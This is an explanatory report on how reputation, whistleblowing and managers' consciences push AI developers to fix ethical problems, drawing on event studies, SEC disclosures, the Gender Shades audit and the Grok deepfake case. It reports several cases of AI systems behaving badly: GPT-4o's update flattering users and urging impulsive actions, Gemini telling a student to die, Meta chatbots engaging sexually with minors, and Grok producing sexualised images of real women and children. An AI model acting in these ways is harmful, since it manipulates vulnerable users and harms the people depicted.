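# Reputation, whistleblowing and conscience as incentives for AI developers to act on ethical problems

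## What could move a developer to fix an ethical problem that no law makes it fix?

Companies that build AI systems sometimes find ethical problems in their own products that no law requires them to fix. For example, a chatbot may flatter people in distress without breaking any enforceable rule. The company may still act because it fears for its reputation, because it expects an employee to speak out, or because the people in charge think the harm is wrong. Researchers have studied these incentives in other industries for decades, and there is a smaller body of research on how much they influence AI companies. In that research, a developer is a company that builds an AI system, as distinct from the people and businesses that use it or are affected by it. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

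In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between holding back an update that users seemed to like and overriding a few colleagues' impressions, and it chose to launch. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. Its answers flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Monday OpenAI was restoring the old version. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described the launch as the wrong call and promised to let such problems block future launches, even when the usage figures look good.

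Nobody outside OpenAI could have considered the testers' doubts on launch day. The public learned of them a week later because the company chose to publish them.

### What outsiders cannot see

This gap is an information asymmetry, meaning that developers know things about their products and conduct that users and regulators do not. Developers know what training data they used, which safety problems arose during development, and how a model performed in internal tests. Much of this stays undisclosed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some reasons for withholding it are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a model secure, but secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed data. Independent researchers cannot easily rebuild a leading model to check it, since training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also keep stronger systems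 in-house than the ones they sell.

In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even to its own disadvantage. Readers outside these companies cannot test either account against the models themselves.

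Users may not notice that a system has harmed them. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts a 2018 complaint against Facebook over a tool that let employers show job advertisements only to men. The plaintiffs' lawyer explained that it was hard to find people who had missed out, because Facebook users don't know which advertisements they aren't being shown.

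### Reputation, whistleblowing and conscience

Reputational risk is the chance that a company loses customers, staff, investors or political goodwill because its conduct becomes known. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, set out the standard economic reasoning in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). If buyers can tell how safe a product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one or avoid it, so even a company that cares only about profit has reason to invest in safety. They doubted that this reasoning would apply well to AI, because buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model and many harms fall on people who never bought anything. A biased tool for assessing defendants before trial, for instance, is more likely to hurt the defendants than the institutions that buy it.

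Whistleblowers are insiders who alert people who may be able to act, inside or outside the organisation, to suspected wrongdoing or danger. They matter here because they have information that outsiders lack. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended whistleblower protection, alongside outside evaluation, as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose.

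Personal conscience means the moral convictions of the people who run a company or work there. Someone moved by conscience wants to prevent a harm because of what it does to others, whether or not it would ever hurt the company. Askell and colleagues mostly leave this motive out of their analysis and treat companies as if they sought only profit. They regard that as a worst case rather than a plausible description, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

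### A condition for acting

A simple inequality shows how these incentives fit together. A company that knows of a problem will repair it if

**p × (L + F) + m > c**

The first term, p, is the chance that the problem becomes known outside the company. L is the reputational loss that would follow, and F is the expected legal cost once people know. On the other side, c is the cost of the repair, including time lost to rivals. The remaining term, m, is the weight decision-makers give to the harm for its own sake. It can be read as the most money they would have the company give up to prevent the harm even if nobody would ever find out.

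Reputation works through L, whistleblowing mainly through p, and conscience through m. Other things can also change p: users may notice a fault, journalists may uncover it, or a lawsuit may force the release of documents. Some laws also affect p without requiring a particular fix. California's SB 53, for example, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Legal costs may give a developer a reason to fix a problem even when no law requires it to, because people harmed by a product can sue under general liability law even if the product broke no specific rule. It is uncertain how well such suits will work against AI developers, since a harm is hard to trace to one design choice and several companies may share responsibility for it.

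As an invented example, suppose a repair costs $20 million, exposure would cost $100 million in lost reputation and legal bills, and the managers give no weight to the harm itself. If they put the chance of exposure at 10%, they expect to lose $10 million by doing nothing, so they leave the problem alone. At 30%, they expect to lose $30 million, so they pay for the repair. The repair becomes worth paying for when the chance of exposure exceeds 20%, which is the cost of the repair divided by the cost of exposure.

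| Invented case (amounts in $ million) | p | L + F | m | c | p × (L + F) + m | Repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure unlikely | 10% | 100 | 0 | 20 | 10 | No |
| An insider may well speak out | 30% | 100 | 0 | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| Same, but the public hardly cares | 30% | 30 | 0 | 20 | 9 | No |
| Exposure unlikely, managers care somewhat | 10% | 100 | 12 | 20 | 22 | Yes |
| An insider may speak out, a rival is close behind | 30% | 100 | 0 | 40 | 30 | No |

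### How the incentives depend on one another

Because p multiplies the losses, reputation and whistleblowing each have little effect without the other. A company with a great deal of goodwill to lose has little to fear if nobody can find out about the problem, and an insider's disclosure costs the company almost nothing if customers and courts ignore it. Conscience is added separately, so it can motivate a fix even when the problem would stay secret. It also makes the other incentives more effective. In the fourth row of the table, an 8% chance of exposure is enough to make managers fix the problem if they would give up $12 million for the sake of the people harmed.

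The consciences of people who do not make the decisions also matter, because they can lead those people to expose a problem. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) samples 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation at fault, and at least 87% appeared to have a moral motive, often mixed with others. The sample is small, leans towards famous cases and includes only people who succeeded in reporting something, so it cannot be used to estimate how many troubled employees stay silent. The paper also cites a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers in which integrity, justice and altruism were the leading motives, even though the whistleblowers stood to receive a share of any money recovered. If this holds for AI companies, a developer that hires people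 with strong convictions also raises its own chance of exposure.

But a company can also spend money to lower p. In the 30% case, suppose that spending $5 million on tighter access to test results and on contracts that discourage criticism would cut the chance of exposure to 10%. The company would then expect to lose $15 million in all, less than the $20 million repair, so secrecy would be cheaper. If exposure would cost $200 million rather than $100 million, the expected cost of secrecy would rise to $25 million and the repair would again be cheaper. Public anger can therefore push a company towards hiding a problem or towards fixing it, depending on how large the loss is and how well secrecy works.

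The legal term can have a similar side effect. *AI's existential legal crisis* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that product liability depends on what a company knew and could foresee. A frank internal memo or public warning may then become evidence against the company that wrote it, and VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candour. This is a prediction in a news column, not a finding about what lawyers have done. They also give the opposing argument that developers who spoke openly about dangers and worked to reduce them may escape the worst liability. If the prediction is right, a higher F could lead developers to write less down, and perhaps to test less, which would leave even their managers worse informed.

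Sometimes another company suffers the reputational loss. Many people use a language model through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may take the blame. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this situation mathematically, with one developer selling access to several competing firms and only those firms paying for accidents. The developer still has some reason to invest in safety, because the firms will pay more for a safer model. But the two sides bargain over the fee, and the developer does not collect the full value of its investment. To use invented figures, if a $20 million repair saved the firms $30 million and higher fees returned half of that to the developer, the developer would lose $5 million. Tsoy finds that the developer may therefore spend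 too little on safety, while competition generally leads the firms to spend more on it than would maximise the industry's profit. The analysis covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

Competition discourages repairs mainly because a developer loses more by delaying when a rival is about to release something similar. Askell and colleagues describe how this can become a race to the bottom, in which one company cuts its safety work to gain speed and the others cut theirs to keep up. They note that this depends on a real advantage in coming first, and in some markets the companies that arrive later do better. Where the advantage is real, developers could in principle protect one another by all promising the same precautions, since nobody would lose their place if everyone accepted the same delay. In practice these public promises are voluntary, and no authority can enforce them as such. According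 to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), developers revise them unilaterally and answer to no forum for their safety decisions.

### Where the condition is too simple

The inequality treats a company as one person with one set of values, but court papers from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, suggest that people within a company can differ. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a news report on the filing, describes internal documents in which safety staff warned that the company's AI companions were capable of sexual interactions. The documents allegedly show that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved access for minors anyway. These are one side's claims in a legal dispute. If they are accurate, Meta's safety staff were concerned about the problem, but Zuckerberg, whose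 m decided the matter, was not.

The same lawsuit made test results public. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that the expert witness Damon McCoy cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67% of the time. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) described the product as unreleased, so the tests may have worked as intended in that case.

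Managers also have to guess at the numbers. Nobody can look up the chance that a particular employee will call a journalist, and a company may not know how serious its own problem is. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the April 2025 launch, so it was weighing an impression against favourable figures. A company that is overconfident about its product will estimate p or L too low and do nothing, even though nobody decided to tolerate a harm.

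Delay weakens the incentive further. If exposure is five years away and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, a loss of $100 million counts as about $62 million today. A 30% chance of that loss counts as $18.6 million, so the $20 million repair no longer pays for itself. A company also cannot lose more than it has. Askell and colleagues note that this may lead developers to give too little weight to the largest harms.

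Finally, a dollar figure for m misrepresents some people's convictions. A manager may refuse to ship a product that endangers children, no matter how much the repair costs.

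## When does bad publicity cost a company money?

Economists usually estimate what a scandal costs a company from the fall in its share price. The price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so it should fall within days if they think customers will leave or lenders will charge more. It also falls if they expect fines, refunds and repair bills, which the company would have to pay even if nobody thought worse of it. The reputational penalty is the loss that remains after subtracting these bills.

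### Measuring a reputational penalty

An event study compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return that investors could have expected without it. The researcher first works out how the share normally moves with the market, typically from about a year of daily returns ending shortly before the news. This gives a formula for an ordinary day:

**expected return = α + β × market return**

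Here α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β measures how strongly the share moves with the market. If β is 1.2, the share tends to rise by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%.

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over a few days, often from the day before the announcement to the day after, because some investors hear early and others react late. The researcher then multiplies the sum by the company's market value to get an amount of money, and subtracts the fine, any compensation and the cost of repairs.

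Suppose a company worth $10 billion admits to a fault. Over three days the market rises by 1%, so with a β of 1.2 and an α of zero the company's shares should have risen by 1.2%, but they fall by 3%. The abnormal return is −4.2%, a loss of $420 million. If the company has to pay a $50 million fine and spend $70 million on refunds and repairs, the remaining $300 million is the reputational penalty.

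One company's result proves little, since a takeover rumour or a poor sales forecast may have moved the share price in the same week. Researchers therefore average over many events and hope that unrelated news cancels out. They also need to know when investors first learned of the problem. American investigations often become public in stages over several years, so investors may have guessed at the fine before a regulator announces it.

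News about AI often moves the shares of several companies at once, which also makes it harder to measure one company's loss. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), a note from the economics consultancy Brattle, gives the example of bad news about the chipmaker Intel that lifts the shares of its rival AMD. If a researcher measures Intel against an industry index that includes AMD, the same news raises the index. Intel's expected return then comes out too high, and its loss looks larger than it was.

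### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Britain in the 2000s was unusually well suited to studying what bad publicity costs a company. Its financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority, normally announced a case only after it had finished investigating and set the payments, and investors hardly ever sued afterwards. Investors therefore learned the bad news and the amount the company had to pay on the same day. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015) examined 341 announcements by the authority and the London Stock Exchange between 2001 and January 2011, of which only 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They kept 40 of the 83, dropping cases in which the news had leaked, the compensation was unclear, the company had changed hands or other news had come out at the same time.

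They then separated harm to people who trade with the company, such as customers and investors (second-party harm), from harm to people who do not (third-party harm). The averages below are percentages of the company's market value.

| Who suffered | Cases | Abnormal return over three days | Fine | Compensation | Abnormal return after adding back payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | −2.31% |
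| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0% | +0.43% (not statistically significant) |
| All cases | 40 | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | −1.41% |

Armour and colleagues estimate that, on average across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine. If compensation is added to the fine, the averages in the table give a ratio of about five. The loss came entirely from cases in which the company had harmed customers or investors, for instance by mis-selling financial products or telling the market important news too late. Companies that had neglected checks against money laundering, or traded to manipulate a share price, paid larger fines on average, but their shares did not fall.

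Customers punish a company for misconduct that might also harm them. If a bank has mis-sold a pension, its other customers have reason to worry about their own. Some leave, others want better terms, and investors who feel misled demand higher returns. If a bank failed to notice a money launderer, its savers may disapprove, but they have no such reason to worry.

Armour and colleagues also tested whether shares fell because the company had to give up a profitable practice. If so, shares should have fallen more for practices that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, than for lapses such as failing to protect confidential data. They found no such difference. Their evidence on third parties is more limited, because fourteen cases are too few to rule out a modest loss. Also, 29 of the 40 companies were in finance, where customers may be especially quick to react to a breach of trust.

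Pollution provides a test from other industries, since many of the people it harms buy nothing from the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when they broke environmental laws, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, leaving no significant reputational penalty. According to a summary of their work published under the same title by the asset manager Mirova, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and could document fines for 148.

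Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original data and on newer data, and found no significant reputational penalty in either. Polluters therefore paid for harming strangers mainly through legal penalties. In the newer cases, the average legal penalty was higher in dollars but smaller relative to the companies' value, and share prices fell less.

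For AI developers, this pattern would mean that some ethical problems cost much more than others. A chatbot that gives its own subscribers bad medical advice threatens the developer's sales, but paying customers may remain satisfied with an image generator that strangers use to fake photographs of a schoolgirl.

### What makes investors react

A much larger study suggests that most bad news costs companies very little. *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) examined 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance (ESG) misconduct at 2,309 US-listed companies between 2007 and 2020. On average, shares did 0.08% worse than expected over three days and 0.12% worse over seven. For the average company in the sample, worth about $75 billion, a 0.12% loss is roughly $90 million.

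That loss is real money, but an executive who watched only one company's share price could not tell the effect of a typical item of bad news from the movements of an ordinary week. The seven-day abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 6.55%, more than fifty times the average loss.

Losses vary widely around the average, partly because some outlets are more influential than others. When the news appeared in a more influential source, the seven-day loss was 0.19%, while news in obscure sources had no detectable effect. For serious incidents in influential outlets, the loss reached 0.22%. A whistleblower's disclosure that only a small newsletter picks up may therefore cost the company nothing on the stock market.

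Investors also cared whether the problem was likely to affect the company's finances. Muktadir-Al-Mukit classified incidents using an industry standard that lists the financially important issues for each line of business. The seven-day loss was 0.20% for incidents involving listed issues and 0.07% for the rest. News about the environment moved share prices only when the incident was severe. ExxonMobil, for example, faced heavy criticism throughout 2025 and early 2026 for its stance on shareholders' climate resolutions, but its shares still reached a record high in the first quarter of 2026.

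Some harm to outsiders did cost companies money in this study. Shares fell after news about damage to local communities, whose members need not be customers. Union Carbide's share price dropped by 31.5% after the 1984 gas leak at its plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 3,000 people immediately. But these figures are abnormal returns with no fines or damages subtracted, so they don't show how much of the loss was reputational. Union Carbide's investors, for example, had good reason to expect enormous legal claims.

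A company that spends money to repair its reputation may still do little for the people it hurt. In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues classified 21,932 press releases from companies that had committed major violations of environmental, labour or consumer-safety laws. After the violations came to light, the companies took more steps to build their reputations, but those steps typically did not benefit the people the violations had affected.

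### Share prices after AI failures

Research on AI failures is newer and covers fewer cases. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, ran an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Inaccurate results had the largest effect, followed by safety failures, privacy failures and unfair treatment. This order roughly fits the contrast between customers and strangers. A customer who gets wrong answers has a reason to cancel the service, but a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool was never the employer's customer.

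Song and colleagues also found that small companies lost proportionally more than large ones, and that recent failures did more damage than older ones. A few unusual cases could change the ranking of the four types, because the 120 events average only 30 per type.

In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) studied five American banks and financial companies and found that AI incidents came with an average abnormal return of −21.04%. That is about nine times the reputational loss that Armour and colleagues measured for companies that had wronged their own customers or investors.

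Five companies are too few to support a general figure of 21%. If four of them had lost 5% and the fifth about 85%, the average would be 21% even though the typical loss was 5%. With so few companies, one bankruptcy scare or bad earnings report in the same week can also skew the average. In the same study, the rest of the financial industry lost 0.13% over three days, which is closer to what larger studies find for bad news in general. The 21% figure shows that a company can suffer a severe loss around an AI incident, but a bank that used it to predict the loss from its own next incident would probably be far off.

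Larger samples can mislead too. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied hacks, data breaches and similar events between 2012 and 2022. Shares fell by 0.89% on average, which looked very unlikely to be chance under the usual statistical test. But that test assumes that the incidents are independent and that prices vary no more than usual around the news. Companies that suffer cyber incidents tend to resemble one another, so their shares move together, and the incident itself makes prices more volatile. After correcting for both problems, Maréchal and colleagues could no longer distinguish the average loss from chance.

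A small overlap between cases is enough to cause this. If 120 abnormal returns have an average correlation of only 0.02, the true margin of error is about 1.8 times what the simple formula gives. A result that seemed to be three standard errors from zero, enough for most economists to accept it, is then only 1.6 away, which is too close to zero for them. AI failures may well overlap in this way, since many happen at a few large technology companies.

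After the correction, data breaches still cost companies an average of 1.3%, and companies in the health sector lost 5.2%. Breaches often expose customers' records, so these losses are also consistent with customers reacting to what may happen to them.

Investors may also mark down a company's shares before anything goes wrong. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied share prices in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which made investors think about both the benefits and the risks of AI for companies. Shares in companies with the worst ESG ratings fell 2.9% below their expected returns, while shares in those with the best ratings gained about 1%. The gap was larger among companies more exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security mattered most. The prices of options that pay out when a share collapses also rose more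 for companies with poor ratings, but analysts did not change their profit forecasts. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted a higher return for holding shares that might suffer a sudden AI-related loss.

This is the best evidence that markets reward companies for taking precautions with AI, because the companies had not yet done anything wrong. A company that investors trust less has to offer them more to raise money. But all the returns come from the same two weeks, so anything else that hurt poorly rated companies at the time could have contributed. Ceccarelli and Wang controlled for industry and for how much each company stood to gain from AI, and found a similar gap a year later, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. But they excluded technology companies because they wanted to study businesses that use AI, so their results provide little evidence about how investors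 treat AI developers.

### What companies tell their investors about AI

Companies whose shares trade on American exchanges must describe their material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. Under this standard, called financial materiality, harm to other people counts only if it may also cost the company money. Under impact materiality, companies must disclose harm to people their business affects, even if it never costs the company anything. European standards for sustainability reporting require both kinds of disclosure, an approach called double materiality, but none of their ten topics deals specifically with AI.

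In 2023, 12% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, named AI as a material risk. By 2025, 72% did, according to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*. Damage to reputation was the risk they mentioned most often, at 38%. They worried mainly about AI projects that fail to deliver, mistakes in consumer products, and mishandled personal data. These are mostly problems that their own customers would notice.

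The rise could mean that companies have become franker about the harm their systems do, or only that their lawyers have added standard warnings. To test this, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared the warnings with reported incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used language models to help sort incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and checked samples of the models' work against a human coder's. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had ever named that type of risk.

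For example, in November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about the type of risk in the Gemini incident, and it did so again in its next filing. It did not name the type of harm that the Turkish outlets suffered as a risk, either before or afterwards.

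In half of the 1,901 incidents, as in the Turkish one, the company never named the type of risk. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They did so for 2% of social system harms (four of 169), which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether this gap arose because some companies disclose more than others. Alphabet had warned of the relevant risk before 66% of its system failures and before none of its social system harms, and the figures for Microsoft and Meta were similar. The researchers also shuffled the types of risk at random among each company's incidents. If the kind of harm had made no difference, companies would have warned of about 29% of social system harms, but they had warned of 1%.

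The comparison favors the companies because it counts a vague sentence about AI errors as disclosure of every later error, and counts an incident as disclosed if any one of the companies involved named the risk. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). When a risk that a company had warned of came true, the company's next filing usually repeated the old passage or changed it without adding anything about that risk. In 245 of the 383 cases where companies disclosed the risk behind a failure of system safety, the passages mentioned only harm to the company, such as lawsuits or lost revenue.

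Disclosure has become much broader. Companies never named the risk behind 68% of incidents in 2022, compared with 26% in the first half of 2026. For discrimination and toxic content that harmed groups of people or society, this share fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. For social system harms, it fell only from 99% to 96%. The additional warnings that the Conference Board counted therefore covered many harms to identifiable people but almost none of the harm to society at large.

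Amazon and Apple are exceptions to the general pattern. Amazon had rarely warned of the relevant risk even when its systems injured its workers, and Apple had rarely done so when its systems failed its users. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that one incident may be too small to matter to investors in such a large company. They also stress that a missing warning does not show that a company broke the law. Their databases depend on media coverage, so they miss harm that no journalist reported.

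A company can benefit financially from warning investors about AI risks. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding by Jiang, Neyland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias*, that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. Investors may have already lowered the price when they read the warning. Mirova, summarising other research on AI disclosures, reports that companies that list AI as a risk later have a higher risk of extreme share-price losses, so at least some of the warnings carry information. The warning may also only make the incident less surprising, in which case a company could mention a fault in general terms as a cheap alternative to repairing it.

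### Do harms to third parties come back to the company?

Defenders of financial materiality argue that companies need not report harm to others separately, because it eventually reaches investors as fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. If they are right, a developer that looks after its shareholders' long-term interests will also look after everyone else.

The research on pollution and the filings both partly support them. Polluters lost money for harming strangers, and the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. People who suffer discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, sue or stop using a service, and in their filings companies now warn investors about these risks far more often than before 2024. Allmendinger and colleagues cannot say which event caused the change, since ChatGPT's release and several new rules came close together.

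But harming people costs a company money only if someone can make it pay. When false information spreads through a country, each person loses a little and hardly anyone has a claim that a court would hear. Even when the victims are clear, as in fraud, the company may not have to pay. Criminals have run scam advertisements with faked videos on Facebook, for example, and the people they cheated lost money, but American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. In their filings, companies never named the risk behind 42% of fraud incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues could see the filings but not the costs, so some of these harms may have cost companies money without the companies saying so.

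They propose that public authorities should make such harms expensive. The EU's AI Act, for instance, lets authorities fine a company that breaks its bans on certain uses of AI up to €35 million, or up to 7% of the company's yearly worldwide revenue if that is more. A large enough fine would give shareholders a reason to care about people who are not customers. But the company would then be acting because of the law, so such fines do not help with problems that no law covers.

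Better disclosure might help with some of those. Allmendinger and colleagues point to American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want the SEC to define which AI incidents are material and require companies to report them, as it has done for cyber incidents since 2023. The SEC has so far declined to write AI-specific rules. A rule limited to financial materiality would still leave out harm that costs investors nothing.

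### Developers without a share price

Event studies need shares that trade daily, and SEC filings come only from companies that raise money from the public, so neither kind of research covered several of the most important AI developers. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet, but they had to exclude OpenAI and Anthropic because both were private.

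A private developer can still lose customers, staff and investors, but it has no daily share price to show the loss. Its value is revealed only when it raises money or when shareholders sell privately. That may be months after the news, and by then a new model or contract may have affected the value more. The share price of a listed company that has invested in the developer is a poor substitute. If the stake makes up 5% of the investor's value and a scandal cuts the developer's value by 10%, the investor's shares should fall by 0.5%, which could easily happen on an ordinary day.

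For a large listed company like Alphabet, a faulty AI product may be a small part of the business, and Armour and colleagues found that larger companies lost a smaller share of their value. Still, if a company is worth $1 trillion, a 0.1% loss is $1 billion, more than many repairs would cost. But an event study could not reliably detect a 0.1% loss from one incident, and the managers could not be sure of it either.

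Share prices also measure only what investors believe at the time. If engineers lose faith in their employer and leave over the next two years, the share price in the three days after the news may reflect little of that. Studies of this kind can estimate what exposure costs a company, but they all leave out misconduct that companies kept secret.

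## What has public pressure changed at AI companies?

A falling share price gives managers a reason to fix a problem, but it doesn't show whether they did. Better evidence comes from managers' accounts of their own decisions and from cases where a problem became public and someone later checked what the company had done. In those cases, AI companies made the most complete changes when the harm was visible and clearly came from one company's product, and the problem was cheap to fix.

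### What managers say moves them

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers interviewed and surveyed people who dealt with data and AI ethics at American companies. US law required almost none of this work, but interviewees often named reputation and trust among the most important reasons companies paid for it. Many had in mind the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that used Facebook data to try to sway voters. One mentioned journalists' discovery that advertisers could target Facebook users who had written "Jew Hater" in their profiles, and added that what the law requires doesn't matter to a company's reputation.

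Companies that sell to consumers felt most exposed, because shoppers who dislike what a company does with their data can shop elsewhere. After its lawyers cleared a project, one retailer always asked whether the project also put the customer first and suited the brand. In the survey, 86% of companies that sold mainly to consumers had a policy for managing the risks of big data, compared with 57% of those that sold mainly to other businesses. Business customers can be demanding too, since they read a contract worth millions more carefully than most people read a privacy policy. But they do so to protect themselves, which may do little for the people the data describes.

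Policies were also more common in industries that had faced criticism in the media (77%, compared with 40% in other industries) or pressure from employees or investors (80%, compared with 58%). The survey was small, and none of these differences was statistically significant. A company can also have a policy without having repaired anything.

The interviewees gave other reasons. Some expected new laws and hoped to prevent them, shape them or be ready for them. Others feared losing data scientists who objected to the company's practices, and a few said the company simply acted on its values. We can't tell from the interviews which reason mattered most, and people who manage ethics for a living have an interest in saying that it benefits the company.

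### Facial analysis and the Gender Shades audit

In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its program as Face++. The programs guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The audit, called Gender Shades, used photographs of members of parliaments, with roughly equal numbers of men and women, and of people with lighter and darker skin. All three programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with the group they handled best. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

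All three companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results. In August 2018, researchers repeated the test and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and a small company called Kairos. The table shows the error gap, which is the difference between the error rates for the worst-served and best-served groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error gap, May 2017 (percentage points) | Error gap, August 2018 (percentage points) |
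|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

In 2018, Amazon's and Kairos's gaps were about as large as those of the named companies before the audit. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved as well. Naming several competitors at once probably helped, because a company that did nothing would have looked worse beside a rival that had fixed its product.

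Few laws dealt with facial analysis at the time, so reputation is a plausible explanation for the repairs. The repairs were also good for business, because the new versions of all three programs made fewer mistakes overall, which made them better products even for customers who didn't care about fairness. IBM and Microsoft suggested that the improvement came from more varied training data.

The repairs were narrow. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. IBM also created a new problem when it tried to collect more varied faces, by taking photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

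Larger changes came in June 2020, during mass protests for racial equality in the United States. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress had regulated the technology. Several American cities had already restricted facial recognition, so the companies faced new laws as well as public anger. Campaigners had cited the audit in letters to companies and officials, but it was only one of several influences.

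### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025, people on the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people. Users had it undress women and children and put them in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

Grok posted the pictures publicly on X, so outsiders could find out without a leak. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts from the week after Christmas that mentioned Grok. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

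Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people, and Ofcom called this "a welcome development". The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the block applied to all users, but only in places where such images are illegal.

That limit suggests X was responding mainly to the law. The outcry was international, so a company trying to protect its reputation would have had good reason to block the images everywhere. Legal risk varies by country, and it was large in Britain, where Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Elon Musk, who controls X and Grok's developer, xAI, dismissed the British measures as "any excuse for censorship". Public anger still mattered indirectly, since Ofcom acted in response to reports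 about the images.

The change was also incomplete. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. In July, British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December.

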